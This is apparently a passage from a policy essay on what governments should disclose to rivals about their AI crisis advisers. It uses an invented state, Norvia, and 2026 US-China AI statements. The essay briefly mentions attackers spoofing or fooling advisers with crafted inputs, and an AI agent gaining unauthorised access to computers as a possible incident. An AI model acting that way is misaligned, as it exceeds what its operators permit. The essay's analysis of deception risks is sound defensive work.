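The analogy with trading programs fails for advisers in several ways. The programs carried out their own trades, whereas an adviser's output has no effect until a leader acts on it. The programs could also respond to each other thousands of times a minute, but ships take days to arrive and even a raised alert takes hours to become visible. Two AI advisers might revise their forecasts every second without much effect if they had no new information. The comparison is closer for automated weapons, or for a leader who approves recommendations as fast as they appear.

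The analogy also understates the danger. The exchange had the authority to stop everyone at once, and a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return. Other exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices. Two rival governments have no higher authority that could halt a crisis, and they can't undo a missile strike.

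## Choosing what to disclose about AI advice

A government that can't count on anyone to halt a crisis has to decide in peacetime what to tell its rival about its AI adviser. Saying nothing is risky. In the CSIS wargames, the players who didn't know how far their rival relied on AI ordered the harder strikes in the last round. In the first round they had wanted more surveillance to find out, although some feared this would push the rival to deploy forces. But a state that discloses everything shows its rival how to get around its defences.

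### A procedure

Officials can put every possible disclosure through the same steps:

1. Work out which of the rival's estimates it would change: the chance that the state punishes aggression, the chance that it attacks a rival that holds back, or the meaning of an alert or deployment. If it would change none of them, leave it out.
2. Ask whether the rival could check the claim. If not, ask whether a false claim would cost the state anything. If the answer to both is no, expect the rival to ignore it.
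3. List what a hostile reader could do with the information.
4. Publish it, tell the rival privately or withhold it, and make somebody responsible for keeping it up to date.

The procedure tends to favour disclosures that reassure the rival. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 20% chance of being attacked whatever it did would hold back only if it put the chance of punishment at 52% or more, and its middle estimate of that chance was 50%. If the state described how its officers check warnings, and the rival's fear of attack fell to 10%, the threshold would fall to 46%. The same threat would then deter, without the state having to convince anyone that its adviser was firm. Every state would also like to seem harmless, but checking warnings involves people, posts and exercises, which leave more evidence than a tendency inside a model.

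A state should also choose its reporting categories in advance and publish on fixed dates. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, an attacker took silence as proof of weakness. If a government published test results only when they were flattering, its rival would draw the same conclusion from a missing report.

### A disclosure plan for Norvia

Norvia is an invented state with an island that its rival wants. An AI adviser classifies warnings, interprets the rival's behaviour and drafts options for Norvia's president. The adviser is an open-weight commercial model that the military has fine-tuned on classified data. Norvia worries more about the rival blundering into a war than about losing territory in small pieces, so it leans towards openness about the AI's advice.

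| Possible disclosure | What the rival learns | Can the rival check it? | What could the rival exploit? | Norvia's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That AI advises leaders, and at which stages | Alerts and deployments may reflect software as well as resolve | Partly, from contracts, officials' remarks and insiders | A reason to attack or deceive the system | Publish the stages; withhold locations and suppliers |
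| Roles the AI may not perform, such as sending orders to forces or replacing a foreign leader's message with a summary | Its own warnings and offers should reach the president whole | Hardly, though it can ask officials to repeat a message | Very little | Publish |
| The rule for human approval | Who decides, and what officers must do before acting on a warning | Partly, by watching exercises | The time that the checks take | Publish the steps; withhold the timings |
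| Testing practice | How often the adviser mistakes an exercise for an attack | Only if outsiders attend the tests | The scenarios in which the adviser does badly | Publish the method and overall error rate; withhold the scenarios |
| Changes of system | When Norvia's past behaviour becomes a weaker guide | Rarely | A period when staff don't know the new system well | Close call: publish the date but not the product |
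| Malfunctions | That an alarming move was a mistake | Partly, if forces stand down in view | Inputs that fool the adviser | Close call: tell the rival quickly and privately, without the cause |
| Thresholds at which the adviser recommends force | How far it can go | No | It can stop just short | Withhold |
| The model's weights (its trained parameters) and instructions | What the adviser would probably recommend in any situation it tries | No, because Norvia may be running a different copy | It can rehearse deceptions until one works | Withhold |

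Even the mildest entry puts Norvia at a disadvantage, since a rival that knows about the adviser will treat a mobilisation as weaker evidence of resolve. Norvia accepts this because its rival probably already suspects that it has an adviser. It keeps the location secret because CSIS reports that players in the wargames who knew about their rival's AI discussed ways to "spoof and confuse" the applications that help the rival's leaders analyse a crisis.

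Whether to announce a change of AI adviser is a close call. The rival might test Norvia in the first weeks after the announcement, before officers have learned which of the new system's warnings to doubt. But if Norvia keeps quiet, the rival will keep relying on a record that no longer applies. Norvia can reduce the danger by running both systems for a month while the president still reads the old one's output, then announcing the change on the day the new one takes over. It withholds the product's name because the rival could download the public version and question it.

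Norvia also has to decide what counts as a change, since its engineers may edit the adviser's instructions every week. It could rerun a standard set of crises after each edit and announce a change if any recommendation became at least five percentage points more or less common. If the adviser recommends an alert about half the time and Norvia runs each crisis 100 times before the edit and 100 times after, chance alone will produce a gap of at least five points about half the time. With 1,000 runs before and 1,000 after, this would happen less than 3% of the time.

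Norvia has the strongest reason to report a malfunction when it has led Norvia to do something the rival can see. Suppose Norvia raises its alert because the adviser mistook some fishing boats for a landing force, and the rival then thinks it 67% likely that Norvia is planning an attack. Norvia privately tells the rival that the warning was false. A peaceful state would send that message 90% of the time after such a mistake, but a state preparing an attack might send it 80% of the time as cover, so the rival's estimate falls only to 64%. If Norvia also recalls its aircraft within hours, which a state preparing an attack might do only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 18%.

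The argument against reporting every malfunction is that a rival that hears about five false alarms a year will fear a sixth. Norvia therefore reports only malfunctions that led to a visible action, since the rival has already seen the action and may have interpreted it as something worse. It doesn't explain the cause, because a rival that knew which formation of fishing boats had set off the alarm could repeat it to wear out Norvia's forces or hide a real landing. It also avoids blaming the machine, because the American experts whom Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed were less forgiving of a deadly accident when AI was involved, and they might react similarly to a false alarm.

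### Checking claims about software

Inspectors can count missiles because each one has a physical location and a state that destroys one has one fewer. They can't check AI models in the same way, because an engineer can copy a model, change its behaviour with one sentence of instructions, or switch it off during a visit.

Norvia could make some claims checkable with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Norvia could publish the fingerprint of its model, and inspectors could later recalculate it in Norvia's data centre to confirm that the file there was the declared one. They still wouldn't know:

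- whether a different system was advising the president
- what instructions and data the operators gave the model
- how often the president followed the advice
- whether Norvia replaced the model after they left.

Fingerprints might be more useful for settling arguments after a crisis. If Norvia published a fingerprint of each day's log of the adviser's output, a neutral party could later read the log and confirm that nobody had rewritten it. This wouldn't help the rival during the crisis, and Norvia could still leave things out of the log. But officials who expected outsiders to read it would have some reason to be truthful.

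Promises about what AI will not do are the hardest to check. Inspectors may confirm that a declared model is doing its declared job, but no visit can establish that nobody in the building is asking a chatbot what the rival intends. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models make checking harder because states can cheaply convert a civilian model to military use. A rival then can't easily tell why a state is developing or deploying one. Norvia's foreign ministry might buy a model to translate press releases and use it to interpret threats six months later.

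The type of AI also matters. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow the same steps each time, from neural networks, whose decisions people can't always explain or replicate. Inspectors could learn a lot from testing a rules-based system once. Norvia might use one for a narrow job, such as blocking any attack warning that rests on a single sensor, and demonstrate it to the rival. The rival would learn how many sensors it had to fool, but fooling several is harder than fooling one.

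Inspection may also expose secrets. Inspectors would have to feed the adviser realistic data to find out how often it mistakes an exercise for an attack. That data would reveal what Norvia's radars and satellites can see, and the results would reveal where the adviser fails. Both sides could instead write imaginary crises together and test the adviser on those. This would keep Norvia's sensor capabilities secret, but the rival would learn less about how the adviser handles real data.

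### Costs in place of inspection

If the rival can't inspect a claim, it can still ask what Norvia would lose by lying. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It describes a credible signal as a pledge or commitment that will bring policymakers political, reputational or monetary losses if they fail to honour it. This is close to what Fearon called tying hands. The difficulty for Norvia is that breaking a promise about software leads to no such losses unless somebody notices.

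A published ban on certain AI roles therefore does little to convince a rival by itself. It is more convincing if Norvia writes it into law and gives an independent auditor access to the president's staff, because a president who broke the rule would then risk a public scandal. Even a rival that distrusts the president can rely on the ban if it believes the auditor would discover and report a violation. The rival can judge this from the auditor's past reports, and one that embarrassed the government is better evidence than one that praised it.

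Norvia could also employ, say, 60 analysts to assess every warning without seeing the adviser's output. At $150,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year, and a government that meant to defer to its software would have little reason to keep paying them. The rival could see the recruitment and might meet some of the analysts at exercises. Fearon's objection to sunk costs is that money already spent doesn't change a later choice. That objection is weaker here because the president would receive a second opinion in every crisis.

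Unflattering numbers are easier to believe than flattering ones. If Norvia announced that its adviser had mistaken exercises for attacks in 4% of tests, the rival could reasonably assume that the true rate was at least 4%. The rival would have no similar reason to trust an announced rate of zero. But admitting errors could make the rival more afraid of a mistaken strike, so Norvia should publish the error rate together with the steps officers take before they act on a warning.

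Companies also send signals. According to Imbrie and colleagues, compatible messages from government and private-sector leaders can make commitments about AI more credible, but officials may misread signals if they lack the context. Two American positions this year seem to clash. The United States promises human control over nuclear use, but the Pentagon broke with Anthropic partly over the company's restriction on fully autonomous weapons. The positions are compatible, since the promise concerns nuclear weapons and the Pentagon objected to a supplier's limits on lawful uses. But an analyst in Beijing who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that Washington didn't mean its promise.

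CSET acknowledges tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and recommends practising costly signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors. Norvia could use such an exercise to find out whether its rival had noticed the 60 analysts.

### What official statements let a rival infer

Governments have so far mostly promised that a human will decide, but two states can both keep that promise and behave very differently. Suppose that in each state the leader alone would punish aggression half the time, and the adviser recommends punishment 10% of the time. If the adviser's weight is 0.1 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, the first has a 46% chance of punishing and the second has a 14% chance. The threshold in the earlier example was 43%, so only the first state deters its rival.

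The American "human in the loop" promise of 2022 comes closest to covering advice, because it applies to "informing" the president's decisions on nuclear use as well as executing them. But as Lin noted, software could supply all the leader's information without breaking such a promise. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who says he suggested a pledge of this kind in 2021, argues in ChinaTalk that AI has to be "throughout" the nuclear command system, especially in early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. A rival can infer that a person would give the order, but should expect that person to rely partly on software to judge whether an attack is under way.

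McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks the sentence got into the policy almost because they had more pressing matters. The sentence was therefore weak evidence of commitment at the time, although later officials would attract attention if they dropped it. Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022, which is some evidence that the norm is spreading but very little evidence of how either government uses AI before a decision.

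The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was simpler still. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counted it a success because both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. McGuire adds that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy, so a rival may learn more from Beijing's willingness to make the statement than from its wording.

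Readers can easily take the text to promise more than it does. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the text as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. McGuire calls that reading of the American position "profoundly wrong." An analyst who relied on the newspaper would expect warning systems without AI, which neither government had promised.

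In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, which nearly match, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and Beijing calls it AI. According to InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

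Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government broadcaster, for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with attacks and runaway software. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says incidents affecting nuclear command systems should go quickly to both leaders. None of these examples involves bad advice. If an American AI system misread a Chinese exercise and the president raised the alert level in response, officials might not think of it as an AI incident, because nobody would have broken into anything.

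Triolo points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Norvia's malfunction reports show one way to protect it, by describing what the forces did but not how the software failed.

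In November, before travelling to China, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI should prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A rival would like to know about testing practices, but tests on a company's model before release show little about a military version with different instructions and data.

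Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could describe someone who reads a recommendation and clicks to approve it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's words are vaguer and don't mention military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A cautious rival would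 treat the Chinese wording as the limit of what Beijing has accepted. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### "Open algorithms" and stability talks

CSIS has proposed moving "from open skies to open algorithms", a reference to the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. CSIS wants norms or treaties about military attacks on the parts of a nuclear rival's network that process information and support decisions. It also wants unofficial dialogues and tabletop exercises in which, for instance, Americans and Chinese meet before a crisis over Taiwan to discuss how automation affects escalation. Despite the slogan, it doesn't ask governments to publish code.

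Its wargames offer some support. Players who didn't know how their rival used AI wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities and expected this to make the crisis more stable. Some also worried that attacking a rival's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and worsen its advice. A rule against such attacks would address that fear.

However, a state can't avoid hitting its rival's decision systems unless it knows roughly where they are, and that information would be just as useful for attacking them. In the same wargames, players who knew more about the rival's AI leaned towards targeting its decision-making because they hoped to slow the crisis down. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but a planner would still worry about the players' reasoning. A rule against attacking these systems would also be hard to enforce in cyberspace,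 where spying on a system looks much like preparing to disable it.

The exercises are easier to defend because nobody has to reveal secrets. Retired officials from both countries could test commercial models on an imaginary crisis and see, for example, whether a summary leaves out the condition attached to a threat. They would learn nothing definite about each other's military systems, but they might agree on how to word messages so that software is less likely to garble them.

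Messmer proposes a more official approach, in which all nuclear-armed states renew talks on strategic stability and include the role of AI in their military systems, especially nuclear ones. She also wants them to match the Biden–Xi statement, jointly if possible and unilaterally if not. Talks could cover AI advice directly, which the existing statements hardly do. A state could answer a question such as "who checks a warning before your president sees it?" without handing over any software.

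Experience so far is discouraging. At the first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips. McGuire suggested at a panel covered by VOA that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he thought dialogue could still build confidence.

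Talks among all the nuclear-armed states would be harder still. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. China rejects three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. Beijing might find it easier to share information about AI advice, since that wouldn't reduce anyone's arsenal, unless it thought openness helped the side with better software. Israel doesn't even acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it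 could hardly describe how AI informs their use.

Unilateral statements avoid most of these obstacles, but a government can usually drop one without negotiating. Messmer's fallback also covers only launch decisions. A state that chose it could add a commitment about AI advice, such as a promise that its leaders will read the full text of any message a rival sends during a crisis. The rival could test that promise by asking the leader about a detail in the text.
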